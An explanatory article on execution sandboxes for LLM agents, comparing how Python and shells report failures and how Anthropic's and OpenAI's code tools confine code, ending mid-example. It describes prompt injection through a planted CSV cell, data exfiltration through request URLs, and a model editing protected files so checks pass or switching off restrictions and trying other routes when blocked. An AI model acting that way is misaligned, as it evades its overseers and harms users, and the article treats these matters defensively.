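# Execution sandboxes for LLM agents: Python interpreters, shells and their safety properties

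## How an agent runs code: interpreters, shells and sandboxes

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop, in which it proposes an action, receives the result as text, and chooses the next action. In data analysis, the action is usually code, which another program has to run. The execution environment consists of that program, the files the code works on, the installed software, the limits on time and memory, and the network access. A sandbox is a boundary around this environment that limits what the code can read, change or contact.

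Most agents that analyse data use a Python interpreter, a shell such as Bash, or both. The choice is partly a matter of convenience, but it also determines which failures are reported to the model. Developers sometimes credit the interpreter or shell with safety properties that come from the sandbox.

### Once through the loop

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its coding agent as working in a cycle in which the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results, and repeats until the task is complete. A tool is a function that the model can request by name but cannot run itself, such as one that runs a piece of Python. OpenAI explains that a model can only propose shell commands, and a separate program has to collect the proposal, run it and pass the response back. OpenAI calls this program an orchestrator, though harness is the more common name.

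Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, has a few more steps between the model's proposal and the result. *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (Vaughan, 2026) describes them. The harness first determines whether the command may run, which can involve asking for approval. If the command is rejected, the model receives the rejection as its result. Otherwise, the harness selects a sandbox profile, runs the command inside it, captures the output, and appends it to the conversation history. The model then rereads the whole history and makes its next proposal.

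The history therefore grows with every step, and each model call processes all of it. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). The hundredth call then processes 100,000 tokens, and the hundred calls together process about five million, because the total rises with the square of the number of steps. Harnesses can reduce this processing, but the context window, which is the most text a model can handle in one call, is a hard limit. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* points out that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the window. A harness therefore has good reason to shorten long output.

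The model learns about the machine only from the text that reaches this history. If a harness drops an error message or cuts off the end of a long table, the model must first suspect that something is missing, and can then recover it only by running something else. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, argue that many of the largest gains in reliability come from changing the environment around a model without changing the model. This is the reviewers' judgement about the field, not a measurement, but a small example shows how much the environment can matter.

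### What a program leaves behind when it ends

When the harness runs a command, the operating system starts a process, which is a running program with its own memory. A process normally has two text streams to write to, standard output for results and standard error for messages about problems. Many programs keep the two strictly apart. For example, The Open Group's *wc*, the specification for a program that counts lines, reserves standard error for diagnostic messages.

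A process also returns a number, called the exit status, when it ends. According to *Exit Status*, a page of GNU's Bash manual, the number lies between 0 and 255. Zero means success and anything else means failure, so different numbers can indicate different kinds of failure. Bash returns 127 when it cannot find a command and 126 when it finds the file but cannot execute it. When a signal kills the process, Bash returns 128 plus the signal's number. A program that the system kills for using too much memory typically ends with 137, because the system uses signal 9. The program often ends before it can write a message, so a model that receives only 137 must rely on this convention to infer that its code hit a limit.

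An interpreter is a program that reads and runs source code. The Python interpreter keeps the code's variables in its own process's memory, and each value has a type, such as whole number or text. Some agents use a persistent interpreter, whose variables survive from one step to the next, and others use a stateless one, which starts empty each time. A shell is also an interpreter. The Open Group's *Shell Command Language*, the chapter of the POSIX standard that defines the shell, describes it as a "command language interpreter". But a shell does most of its work by starting other programs, which mainly exchange plain text and exit statuses.

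Python also reports failure by raising an exception when an operation cannot continue. Unless the code catches the exception, the program stops there and Python prints a traceback, which gives the type of error and the lines of code that led to it.

### One file, two answers

Take a file called sales.csv with four sales, one of them still unsettled:

```
region,amount
north,100
south,250
east,pending
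north,150
```

A user asks for the average amount. An agent with a Python interpreter would probably use pandas, a widely used Python library for tables:

```python
import pandas as pd
sales = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")
sales["amount"].mean()
```

Pandas infers a type for each column as it reads the file. One cell in the amount column holds a word, so the whole column becomes text, including the three cells that look like numbers. Computing the mean then fails with a TypeError. The cause is fairly easy to see in recent versions because the error message names the column's type. Text columns have had a dedicated type by default since pandas 3.0.0 (*What’s new in 3.0.0 (January 21, 2026)*, 2026), and the pandas migration guide shows the kind of message that appears when code tries to multiply the values in such a column: "Cannot perform reduction 'prod' with string dtype".

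A short mistake can produce a long traceback. Teaching slides by von Gaudecker and Stenhammar show the traceback from a single line of code computing the means of a table that contains country names, with 80 lines cut from the middle. The remaining lines still show the word TypeError, an arrow to the offending line, and the place inside pandas where the conversion failed. A harness that shortens tracebacks would do well to keep the beginning and the end.

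An agent with a shell might send this instead:

```
awk -F, 'NR>1 {s+=$2; n++} END {print s/n}' sales.csv
```

The program awk processes text line by line. Here it splits each line at the commas, skips the header, adds the second field to a running sum, counts the lines, and then prints the sum divided by the count, which is 125. Standard error is empty and the exit status is 0.

The figure comes from the way awk converts text to numbers. According to GNU's *How awk Converts Between Strings and Numbers*, where a number is needed, awk uses any numeric beginning of the text, so "25fix" counts as 25, and it treats text that it cannot interpret as a number as zero. The pending sale therefore adds nothing to the sum but still adds one to the count, and 500 divided by 4 is 125. The mean of the three valid amounts is 166.67, a third higher.

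This is a silent error: a wrong result with no error message and a zero exit status. The answer 125 would be defensible if a pending sale should count as zero, but awk did this by default, without anyone choosing it. Neither the model nor the user has any sign that there was a decision to make.

After the TypeError, the model will probably inspect the column and find "pending". It can then leave the row out, count it as zero or ask the user. After awk's 125, it will probably just report 125. It might still catch the problem if it had printed the file beforehand, which is easy with four rows but harder with forty thousand. It could also have written an awk program that tests each field before adding it, but pandas raises the error here without an explicit test.

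Commas inside a cell cause a similar problem. If the second row were `"south, coast",250`, pandas would treat the quotation marks as the boundaries of one cell and read the amount correctly. The awk command splits at every comma, so it would treat ` coast"` as the amount, convert it to zero, print 62.5, and again exit with status 0.

### Python can fail silently too

Python can hide errors too. If the unsettled cell had read "n/a" instead of "pending", pandas would have treated it as a missing value when loading the file. By default, it does this for a list of strings that includes "n/a", "NA", "null", "None" and a dozen or so others, but not "pending". The current pandas manual no longer gives the full list, only a few examples and "other common representations of missing data".

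With "n/a" in the cell, the column stays numeric and has one gap. The mean function in pandas skips missing values by default, so it returns 166.67 with no warning that it used only three of the four rows. The awk command still prints 125 for the same file, and both programs finish without an error. The correct result depends on whether "n/a" meant that the eastern region had no sales or that nobody had sent in the figure, which neither program can determine.

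A model can make pandas stricter by setting `keep_default_na=False` without supplying its own `na_values` list. No string is then treated as missing, and the TypeError returns. But the model has to set the option before anything has gone wrong.

Older versions of pandas could return a wrong mean instead of an error. pandas' *What's new in 2.1.0 (Aug 30, 2023)* (2023) records that taking the mean of a text column whose entries looked like numbers used to give incorrect numeric results, and that it now raises a TypeError. The results were wrong because Python joins pieces of text when it adds them. If an agent had met the original error, removed the "pending" row and forgotten to convert the rest of the column to numbers, an older pandas would have joined "100", "250" and "150" into 100250150, divided by three, and returned a mean of about 33.4 million. A mean that large is likely to attract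 attention, but one-digit entries gave more believable results. For example, "1" and "2" were joined into 12 and divided by two, which gave a mean of 6.

### Pipelines and the last exit status

Shell users often join programs with a vertical bar, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. This is a pipeline, and it has a reporting problem of its own. Suppose an agent wants to know how many lines a file has, and gets the name wrong:

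```
cat missing.csv | wc -l
```

Suppose a command pipes the output of `cat`, which prints the contents of files, into `wc -l`, which counts lines. If the file doesn't exist, `cat` writes an error message to standard error, sends nothing down the pipe and exits with a non-zero status. `wc -l` receives empty input, prints 0 and exits with status 0. The pipeline reports success because, according to GNU's *Pipelines*, its exit status is that of the last command, even if an earlier one failed.

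The only trace of the failure is the message on standard error, which the pipe does not carry because a plain vertical bar connects only standard output. Vaughan reports that Codex CLI adds both streams and the exit status to the history, so the model would receive the message along with the 0. A harness that returned only standard output would give the model just the 0, which could plausibly mean that the file is empty. Merging the streams within the pipeline is no better. Bash's `|&` operator sends standard error through the pipe along with standard output, so the command prints 1 because `wc` counts the error message as a line of data.

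Bash's pipefail option changes this rule by making a pipeline return the status of the rightmost command that failed, or zero if none did. In *Add set -o pipefail*, Weeks asked the maintainers of POSIX to adopt the option, arguing that in most pipelines people expect every command to succeed, not just the last. The Korn shell had offered it since 1998, and the maintainers accepted the request. Scripts still have to turn it on. It lets an agent catch some failures it would otherwise miss, but it also reports some false ones. For example, when a pipeline reads only the first line of a very large file, the command that takes the line exits early, a signal kills the command still sending data, and pipefail reports a failure even though everything went as intended.

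Scripts without pipes have a related weakness. By default, Bash continues to the next line after a command fails, and the script returns the status of the last command it ran, as GNU notes. A ten-line script can therefore fail at line three and still return a success status, whereas an uncaught exception at that line would stop a Python program.

### Either language can start the other

None of this makes Python safer to give an agent in the sense of limiting the damage its code can do. Python's standard library includes functions that start other programs, including the shell. The POSIX standard also provides for this. According to The Open Group, a shell can read its input from a file, from typed commands, or from the system() and popen() functions, which let other programs pass it commands. A shell can also start Python by name, as it would any other program.

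On a machine with both Python and a shell, an unrestricted Python interpreter can therefore do whatever the shell can, and vice versa. Removing the shell still leaves Python code able to delete files and open network connections without help from any other program. OpenAI is describing a difference in usefulness when it contrasts its code interpreter, "which only executes Python", with a newer shell tool that can also run Go or Java programs. A tool's name indicates which language the model is expected to write, but what the code can reach depends on the permissions of the process and the boundary around it. Programs started by that process normally inherit both.

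How a failure is reported depends on which program does the work. If Python code passes the cat pipeline above to a shell, the shell returns 0 and Python raises no exception. An agent that works in Python but sends most of its commands through a shell therefore loses most of the benefit of tracebacks.

Some systems are exceptions to this equivalence because they give the model a restricted Python that lacks the functions for starting programs or opening files. In those systems, the language itself is part of the boundary, and the protection it provides depends on how complete the restriction is.

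### Three reasons to confine the code

The plainest reason to use a sandbox is that models make mistakes. An agent that tidies sales.csv and saves the result under the same name destroys the only record of the pending sale. If a script tries to enter a folder that does not exist and the shell carries on, the next line can delete files from the folder it was already in. Fairly simple limits go a long way against such accidents, because nothing is deliberately probing the boundary for gaps. The agent can be given a copy of the data instead of the original, write access to only one folder, and a cap on memory and running time. A sandbox does not prevent silent errors, however, and the awk command would still print 125 in the strictest one available.

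Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in data the model reads, which the model may follow as if its user had given them. To analyse a table, an agent usually prints a few rows, which then enter the same history as the user's request. If a cell in the region column contained an instruction to collect other files and send them to some address, the model would read it before choosing its next action. The attacker would not need access to the machine. The potential harm depends on what the code can reach, so the most important limits are on access to secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and to the network. Many systems use a network allowlist, a list of the outside addresses that the code may contact. Even in a sandbox with no network access, injected text could still corrupt the answer, for example by instructing the model to report a higher average.

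The remaining reason is that a model may act against its instructions even when nobody has tampered with the data and the code works as intended. It might edit a file that the user told it to leave alone because the edit makes a check pass, or switch off a restriction that prevents it from finishing a task. Telling the model not to do this is of limited use, because it is already disregarding instructions. Unlike in an accident, the model may also try other routes when one is blocked. The boundary therefore has to hold against code written by a model that can read error messages and adapt, and it has to be enforced where that code cannot change it. It can be enforced by the operating system's own rules, by a container (a set of processes with its own view of files and network that shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system), or by a microVM, a small virtual machine with its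 own kernel.

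## Anthropic's code execution tool: Python, then Bash, then both

Anthropic's code execution tool, available through the Claude API, runs the model's code in a container on Anthropic's servers. The tool first offered only Python, then switched to Bash and a set of file operations, and now offers Bash and a persistent Python interpreter. The container's rules changed much less, so comparing the versions gives a fairly clean view of the effect of changing the language.

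The Claude app has a similar but separate feature, whose limits may differ from those of the API tool. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the feature's name was confusing and compared the feature to OpenAI's Code Interpreter.

### Four versions

Each version's name contains a date, which is often earlier than its release date. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the Python-only version came out on 22 May 2025. The version with Bash and file operations came out on 2 September, although the date in its name is 25 August.

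In the Python-only version, the model sent Python source code to the tool and received standard output, standard error and the exit status. In an example from Anthropic, Claude sends six lines of code to find the mean and standard deviation of ten numbers and gets two printed lines back.

The August version replaced this direct route with two narrower tools, one that runs Bash commands and one that views, creates and edits files. Python stayed in the container, but the model now had to start it from Bash. Anthropic said the new version added file manipulation and support for code in multiple languages, but gave no reason for dropping the direct route. OpenAI has similarly moved from a Python-only interpreter to a shell.

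The version dated 20 January 2026 restored direct Python execution alongside Bash. It added a REPL (read-eval-print loop), a persistent interpreter that takes code in pieces called cells. It also lets code in the sandbox call the developer's other tools, a feature Anthropic calls programmatic tool calling. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, variables persist only with programmatic tool calling, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, accepts the new version but behaves as it did with the August one.

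The version dated 21 May 2026, released on 11 June, runs code the same way. Only the tool description changed, which is the text that explains the tool to the model. It now includes the 90-second limit on each Python cell. Anthropic had announced no newer version by 9 November, the date of the latest entry in its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

### A CSV file and two kinds of Python

Suppose a user uploads sales.csv, the file with one pending sale, and asks again for the average amount. Anthropic loads the file into the container, and Claude uses the file tool to create a script called average.py:

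```python
import pandas as pd
sales = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")
print(sales["amount"].mean())
```

Claude learns from this step only whether a file of that name already existed. Nothing has run yet, so a misspelt column name would go unnoticed.

Claude then runs `python average.py` as a Bash command. The result has separate fields for standard output, standard error and the exit status, which Anthropic calls the return code. Here standard output is empty, standard error holds a traceback that ends in a TypeError, and the return code is 1.

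Claude can now look at the file, find "pending" and edit the script. For an edit, it supplies the old text and the replacement and gets the changed lines back, so it can correct one line of a long script without resending the rest. A common repair is `pd.to_numeric(sales["amount"], errors="coerce")`, which turns every cell that pandas cannot read as a number into a missing value. The second run prints a value that rounds to 166.67, with empty standard error and a return code of 0.

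That repair also removes the check that caught the problem. If next month's file contains "25O", with a letter O instead of a zero, the same script will drop the sale without raising an error. Claude could guard against this by having the script print how many rows it dropped.

The tool reports one return code for the whole Bash command. If Claude shortens the output with `python average.py | head -5`, the return code is that of `head`, the last command in the pipeline, even when the script fails. Claude still receives the traceback, because the tool returns standard error in its own field, but an application that logs only return codes would record a success. The Python-only version didn't have this problem because it had no shell between the script and its exit status.

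The REPL keeps its variables between calls, while each script that Claude runs from Bash starts without them. Both can now run in the same container, where they share files but not memory, so a script can use a table loaded in a cell only if the cell first saves it to disk. Researchers have separately tested how much persistent variables help.

### Calling other tools from inside the sandbox

Anthropic's reasons for programmatic tool calling are that an ordinary tool call puts its whole result into the model's context, and that each call requires another pass through the model. *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of finding which members of a team of 20 have exceeded their travel budget, when each person has 50 to 100 expense items. With ordinary calls, Claude would read between 1,000 and 2,000 items and add them up itself. With programmatic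 calling, it writes a Python script that fetches the items, adds them up, compares the totals with the budgets and prints only the people who overspent.

To allow this, the developer marks a tool as callable from code, and the API turns the tool's definition into a Python function. The script pauses when it calls the function, and the API sends a request to the developer's application, which runs the tool on its own machines and returns the result as text. The script then continues, and Claude receives only its final output.

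The savings depend on how much there is to filter. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* reports that the method cut billed input tokens by about 38 percent on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. On τ²-bench, which covers airline, retail and telecom businesses, scores were also unchanged, but the method cost about 8 percent more. The model makes only one or two calls per turn there, in sequence, so a script has little to combine. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the unfavourable result makes its findings easier to believe.

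A drawback of the method is that Claude cannot notice a problem in data it never reads. In one of Anthropic's examples, a script fetches a server log, keeps the lines that contain "ERROR", and prints how many it found. In another, a tool fails and returns the text "Error: Query timeout - table lock exceeded 30 seconds". If the log tool failed with that message, the script would print "Found 0 errors", because its search is case-sensitive. In an ordinary tool call, Claude would have read the message and recognised the failure. Anthropic says that tasks benefit less from the method when Claude should reason about all the intermediate results.

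If the application takes more than about four minutes to answer a tool call, the call raises a TimeoutError in Claude's code. In Anthropic's example, the error appears in standard error but the return code is 0, so the return code isn't a reliable way to detect this failure either. Claude typically retries the call, and if the application had already carried out the original request but answered too late, the action happens twice. This is harmless when the tool reads a database but could do harm when it makes a payment. Anthropic recommends programmatic calling for operations that are safe to retry.

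These calls also reach outside the sandbox. The container has no internet access, but the developer's tools run elsewhere, with whatever access the developer has given them. If one of them sends email, a loop in Claude's script can send a hundred messages before Claude reads any result. The setting that marks a tool as callable from code guides whether Claude calls it from code or directly, and each request includes a field that identifies where the call came from. An application that needs a firm rule can check that field, and it can also limit the number of calls. Anthropic also warns that a program that executes a tool's output as code can be open to code injection.

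### What Claude learns from each failure

Some failures come back as ordinary results, with whatever the code had printed. Others produce only an error code.

| What went wrong | What comes back | What Claude can tell |
|---|---|---|
| The program failed | Both output streams and a non-zero return code | Usually the type of error and the line |
| A Python cell ran past 90 seconds | An ordinary result with a non-zero return code and a `detection_timeout` message | The code was too slow or got stuck |
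| The whole call ran past the maximum time | The error code `execution_time_exceeded` | The call took too long, but not how far it got |
| A command's output was too large | The error code `output_file_too_large` | The command printed too much, but not what it printed |
| The container had expired | The API returns an error for the whole request | Nothing, until the application sends a new request |

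Claude can respond to a traceback by fixing its code, but most of the error codes call for a different way of working. After `execution_time_exceeded`, Claude can split the job into shorter calls that each save their results. After `output_file_too_large`, it can send the output to a file and read part of it. In both cases it has to guess how much smaller to make the call or the output, because Anthropic doesn't document the maximum time for a call or the maximum size of its output.

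Claude Managed Agents, a separate product in which Anthropic runs the whole agent loop, handles large output more helpfully. According to Anthropic, it saves output of more than 100,000 characters to a file in the sandbox and gives the model a shortened preview with the file's location. The model can then search the rest without running the command again.

Anthropic's handling of expired containers seems to have changed during 2026. The June edition of its *Code execution tool* listed `container_expired` among the tool's errors. The current list omits it, and Anthropic now tells developers to resend the request without the old container's identifier, which creates a new container. The new container is empty, but the conversation history may still describe files that Claude made in the old one. Unless the application restores those files or tells Claude that they are gone, Claude will probably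 find out by trying to open one.

Other error codes concern the service, and rewriting the script doesn't fix them. `unavailable` means the tool is temporarily down, and `too_many_requests` means the application has reached a usage limit. On 14 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Issues with Code Execution Tool* (2026), a faulty update made two of the company's services incompatible, and requests that used the tool produced errors for about ten hours. An agent that mistook such an error for a bug in its own code could spend many steps changing a working program.

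### Planning around a known time limit

The January version already had the 90-second limit on Python cells, but Claude could discover it only by exceeding it. Anthropic added the limit to the tool description so that Claude could "budget long-running cells".

Suppose a calculation over two million rows would take five minutes. A model that hasn't been told about the 90-second limit will probably run the whole calculation, get a timeout, and then have to work out whether the code was stuck, nearly finished or far too slow. If it has been told, it can first time the calculation on 20,000 rows. If that takes three seconds, all two million should take about 300, so the work has to be split across at least four cells, or five or six to leave a margin. Each cell can save its part of the result before the next one starts.

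The estimate works only if the running time grows in proportion to the number of rows. Comparing every row with every other row takes 10,000 times as long for 100 times as many rows, so a model that assumed proportional growth would still hit the limit. It could then look for a faster method or run the calculation as a script from Bash. The cell limit does not apply there, but the undocumented limit on the whole call does. Running several processes at once would not speed up heavy calculation much, because the container has only one CPU.

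The limit counts elapsed time, including time when the processor is idle. The clock presumably pauses while a cell waits for one of the developer's tools, since Anthropic's example of a tool timeout shows a wait of 270 seconds. Anthropic gives no measurement of how much the disclosure helps, though it takes up only about a sentence of the model's context.

### Missing files and mistaken locations

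The tool creates a new, empty folder for each Bash command so that users can receive the files it produces, such as charts. The command can find the folder's location in the variable `$OUTPUT_DIR`. When the command ends, the API captures the files at the top level of that folder and gives the application an identifier for each. Files anywhere else stay in the container.

Claude does not receive the list of captured files. If it saves a chart in the wrong folder, the script succeeds, the return code is 0, and Claude may tell the user that the chart is ready when the application has received nothing. Anthropic therefore suggests prompting Claude to copy the file and list the folder in one command:

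```
python /tmp/make_report.py && cp /tmp/report.pdf "$OUTPUT_DIR/" && ls "$OUTPUT_DIR"
```

The `&&` operator runs the next command only if the previous one succeeded, so a failure in the script stops the sequence and gives a non-zero return code. The listing has to be in the same command because the next command gets a new folder, which would be empty even if the capture had worked. The listing shows the names of both files and subfolders, but the API does not capture what is inside a subfolder. If a file is in the wrong place, the application can still recover it by reusing the container and asking Claude to copy it.

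Some developers give Claude their own shell tool, which runs on their computers, alongside Anthropic's container. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes picks the wrong tool or acts as if the two environments shared files and variables. A developer can end up with both environments unintentionally, because the current web search and web fetch tools turn on code execution automatically.

If Claude cleans sales.csv in Anthropic's container and then looks for the cleaned copy on the developer's machine, it will normally get a "no such file" message and can correct itself. The problem is worse if both places have a file called sales.csv, because Claude could remove the pending sale from one copy and compute the average from the other without a shell command such as awk reporting an error. Using different file names in the two environments would make this mistake produce an error message.

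Anthropic's remedy is a set of instructions for the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. They tell Claude when to use each environment, that nothing carries over between them, and that it must pass results across explicitly. This makes Claude less likely to confuse the environments, but it still can. Such a mistake also affects security, because the restrictions on Anthropic's container do not cover a command that Claude sends to the developer's shell.

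### What the container prevents and what it costs

Anthropic's main isolation rules were the same for the Python-only tool in May 2025 as they are now. The code has no internet access, cannot reach the host system or other containers, and can use only the files in its workspace. Adding Bash did not require stronger isolation, probably because Python can already start other programs. The documentation for the Bash version lists a higher memory limit (5 GiB, up from 1 GiB) and a longer container lifetime (30 days, up from one hour). Anthropic does not describe there what enforces the isolation, which matters because an ordinary container shares the host's kernel.

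The ban on internet access is the most important protection against prompt injection, because it stops code in the container from sending files to an attacker. Claude could still include the files' contents in its answer or pass them to one of the developer's tools. The ban also stops an analyst's script from fetching today's exchange rates or querying the company's database, so someone has to upload the data first or the developer has to provide a tool that fetches it.

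Claude cannot install packages because the container has no internet access. This keeps out malicious or broken packages and protects analysts from unexpected library changes. The container comes with pandas, NumPy, SciPy, scikit-learn, statsmodels and other common libraries, which cover most work with tables. If a specialised method is missing, Claude has to write it from scratch or choose another. For some time, Anthropic's documentation misleadingly described Bash as useful for "package management". The phrase was still there in June 2026, but Anthropic has since removed it.

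The limits on memory and processing stop one job from taking resources that others need. Five GiB of memory is ample for most spreadsheets, but a table can take up several times as much memory as its CSV file, especially if it has a lot of text, so a two-gigabyte file could be too large to load at once. Claude can read it in parts, or put it into SQLite, a small database program in the container that works from disk. The original file and the database must both fit within the disk limit, which is also 5 GiB. The single CPU mainly makes work slower, for example when a statistical method repeats the same calculation on thousands of random samples.

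Anthropic may keep uploaded files and results until the 30-day expiry. The tool is not eligible for the company's zero-data-retention arrangement, which could rule it out for confidential records. Files that Claude produces for download stay in Anthropic's file store until someone deletes them.

To reuse a container within the 30 days, an application must include the container's identifier in its request. Otherwise, the request gets a new container and the application can't access the earlier files from it, even though they still exist. After about five minutes without activity, Anthropic saves the container's state and restores it at the next request. The expiry time returned by the API can mislead developers because it is a shorter limit that keeps moving, not the 30-day limit.

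Developers who need network access can use Claude Managed Agents, which can use a network allowlist to give the sandbox access to selected addresses. Code or a model that can contact an allowed address can still leak stolen data by putting it in the URL it requests. Anthropic reduced this risk in October 2026 for the product's web fetch tool, which now opens only URLs that have appeared in certain parts of the session, such as a user's message or a search result. The tool does not open a URL that appears only in Claude's own text or in the output of a Bash command.

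## ChatGPT's code interpreter and OpenAI's shell tool

OpenAI runs model-written code in ChatGPT and in containers that developers use through its API. Like Anthropic, OpenAI moved from Python to a shell, but it has changed its network rules much more. At different times, its products have given the model's code no network access, access to software packages only, or access to the whole internet.

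### Python and uploaded files

OpenAI released ChatGPT's code interpreter in March 2023. TechCrunch described it as a Python interpreter in a "sandboxed, firewalled environment" with disk space. Users could upload files and download the results, and OpenAI recommended the feature for mathematics, data analysis and converting files between formats. The code could not make web requests or download packages. *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* describes a later attempt to reach the public internet from inside the container, which failed even with a numeric IP address. The container also ran IPython, an interactive form of Python that keeps variables between pieces of code.

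If a package was missing, the user could supply it. In *Expanding ChatGPT Code Interpreter with Python packages, Deno and Lua* (April 2023), Willison described downloading a package as a wheel, a file ready to install, and uploading it to ChatGPT, which installed it for the rest of the chat. If the package needed others that the container lacked, he had to upload those too. A person chose every file that went in, and the container needed no outside connection.

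ChatGPT had no shell tool, so shell commands and other programs ran only through Python. Willison uploaded Deno, a program that runs JavaScript, and ChatGPT wrote Python code that unpacked it, made it executable and started it with `subprocess`, Python's standard module for running other programs. He then ran Lua programs the same way. The restriction to Python therefore did not limit which programs could run in the container.

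Running programs through Python also changed the error information ChatGPT received when they failed. Its code for starting Deno caught any exception and stored the exception's text in the variable meant for normal output. If Deno had failed with a non-zero exit status, that variable would have held a sentence giving the status, without a traceback or Deno's own error message.

Willison often got replies from ChatGPT that it could not run uploaded programs, but running them still seemed to work if he persisted. A model's description of its sandbox is therefore poor evidence of what the sandbox blocks.

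### Direct Bash and a package proxy

*ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (Willison, 2026) reports that by January 2026 ChatGPT could run Bash commands directly and use ten more languages, including JavaScript, Java and C++. Willison could find no documentation for these new features, which also worked in a free account. Some of his information came from asking ChatGPT about its tools, but he also checked the app's activity panel, which shows the commands that ran and their output.

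Ordinary outbound requests still failed, but ChatGPT could install packages with `pip` and `npm`, the usual installers for Python and JavaScript. OpenAI had set up a package proxy, a server that passes packages to the container without giving it general internet access. Settings in the container directed `pip` to this proxy instead of PyPI, the public index of Python packages, so the model could use a normal `pip install` command.

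In one of Willison's tests, ChatGPT recovered from a failed installation. He had asked it to install a fun JavaScript package. The first command printed only two version numbers and no error message, which could easily have been mistaken for success. ChatGPT then listed the folder, and the listing showed that the installed packages were missing. It ran the installation again, and the output showed that 41 packages had been added.

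For other files, ChatGPT had a separate tool, `container.download`, which fetched a file from a public web address and saved it in the container. When Willison asked about air quality in Los Angeles over 20 years, ChatGPT found the address of a spreadsheet in an error message, downloaded the file with this tool and analysed it in Python. This let ChatGPT get public data even though its Python code had no internet access.

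A download request can also leak data through its address, and `container.download` had a safeguard similar to the one in Anthropic's web fetch tool. When Willison tried to make ChatGPT download from an address it had assembled itself, the tool returned an error because the address had not appeared earlier in the conversation. ChatGPT's browsing tool accepted short text added to an address, but a filter blocked longer text that contained earlier prompts.

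Willison thought the arrangement was safe, but wondered whether it would hold up against an experienced security researcher. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the supposedly isolated container could send data out indirectly, through a channel that OpenAI finished closing on 20 February 2026.

### ChatGPT Work and the open internet

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, a mode for longer tasks, alongside the ordinary Chat mode. In August, Willison (2026) found in *Understanding ChatGPT Work* that code in the cloud version could reach the internet, so it could install packages, copy projects from the code-sharing site GitHub and use online services. Users can restrict access to a list of domains, but the default appeared to allow every domain. Work was available only to people paying at least $20 a month. OpenAI's *Introducing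 ChatGPT Work. A More Capable ChatGPT for Education* adds that administrators can control Work's cloud network access.

In ChatGPT, by contrast, code still had no internet access, and by August the package installation that Willison had used in January no longer seemed to work. He had no explanation for the change and complained about OpenAI's changelogs. A prompt that relied on an installed package could therefore work in January and fail in August.

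Each conversation in Chat starts with no files, whereas Work keeps the files from earlier sessions. Willison had 171 session folders in Work. Shlok (2026), in *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, concludes from his tests that OpenAI saves the workspace and restores it onto isolated microVMs as needed. The agent did not look through other tasks' folders on its own, but it could read and change them when he told it to. A prompt injection during one task could therefore expose files from another.

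Work's browser protects passwords better. It runs as a separate service, and users can take over to sign in, so the password does not pass through the model. According to Shlok, new tasks inherit the signed-in sessions, but the agent never sees the stored credentials. The agent can still act on those sites where it has permission, so an attacker who misled it might not need the password.

Willison is mainly concerned that Work combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. He says OpenAI has not explained how it protects such sessions from prompt injection, according to a summary of his post in The AI Wire's *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026). The default could soon affect many more people, since Shlok reports that OpenAI plans to merge Chat and Work by the end of 2026.

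### The shell tool for developers

OpenAI's shell tool gives developers a similar environment through the Responses API, the main interface they use to access OpenAI's models. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes the API as the harness, which forwards the model's commands to a container on OpenAI's servers. The API streams the output back to the model as the command runs, so the model can decide whether to wait or do something else.

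The model can also propose several commands at once, which the API runs in separate sessions. This saves time when searching several files but does not help when one command depends on the result of another.

OpenAI says it added a shell alongside its Python-only code interpreter because a shell supports a "much wider range of use cases". For example, the model can start a web server and use standard command-line programs such as `grep`, which searches text. Part of this gain comes from the software OpenAI installed in the container, since Python code could start those programs too. With a shell, the model can run each command without writing Python code around it.

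Developers can instead run the model's commands on their own machines. OpenAI's *Shell* warns that running arbitrary commands can be dangerous and tells developers to use a sandbox. It also asks them to return the output of failed commands, and any partial output from commands that timed out, so the model can work out what to do next.

#### Long output and large files

The model sets a limit on the length of each command's output before seeing it. If the output is longer, the API keeps the beginning and the end and marks how much it removed from the middle. This suits Python tracebacks but is less helpful for a long log with one important message in the middle. If the model did not save the full output to a file, it may have to run the command again to see what was removed. The shortened output still gives the model more information than Anthropic's `output_file_too_large` error.

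For large tables, Xu and colleagues recommend a SQLite database. The developer describes the columns to the model, which then queries only the rows it needs. This saves a lot of context but, like Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, can hide problems in the data. If sales.csv were in SQLite with its amounts stored as text, SQLite's average function would count "pending" as zero and return 125 without an error, just as awk did.

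Files remain available between requests if the application reuses the same container. In OpenAI's example, the container expires after 20 minutes without activity and OpenAI deletes its data, so the application has to download any files needed later before then. While the container is active, results the model saved to files also stay intact if OpenAI compresses a long conversation history and some details are lost.

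#### Network access and passwords

The shell tool's container has no outbound network access by default. To allow it, an administrator creates a network allowlist for the organisation. The developer then lists the domains that a request needs, and the API rejects the request if any of them is missing from the organisation's list. All outbound traffic goes through an egress proxy, a server that checks each connection against these rules.

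The proxy also handles access keys. If an analysis needs sales figures from a company service that requires a key, the developer gives the key to OpenAI. The model and its code receive only a placeholder such as `$API_KEY`. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key when the code contacts the service, but leaves it unchanged in requests to any other domain.

An injected instruction to print the key would therefore reveal only the placeholder. But the model's code can still use the key with the approved service, so an attacker might get that code to read or delete records there. A read-only key that covers only the figures the analysis needs would limit the damage.

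The defaults are different in OpenAI's newer Agents API, which is still in beta. According to OpenAI, sandboxes there have outbound access unless the developer disables it, restricts it to certain hosts, or uses a template with a stricter policy. A developer who moves an application from the shell tool without setting a network policy could therefore accidentally give the same code open internet access. Microsoft's Azure cloud service also offers the shell tool, but Microsoft says its hosted containers have no outbound access.

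### One missing library under three policies

Suppose a user uploads a file called customers.csv and asks how long a typical customer stays:

```
customer,months,left
Adams,2,yes
Baker,4,yes
Chen,6,no
Diaz,8,yes
Evans,12,no
```

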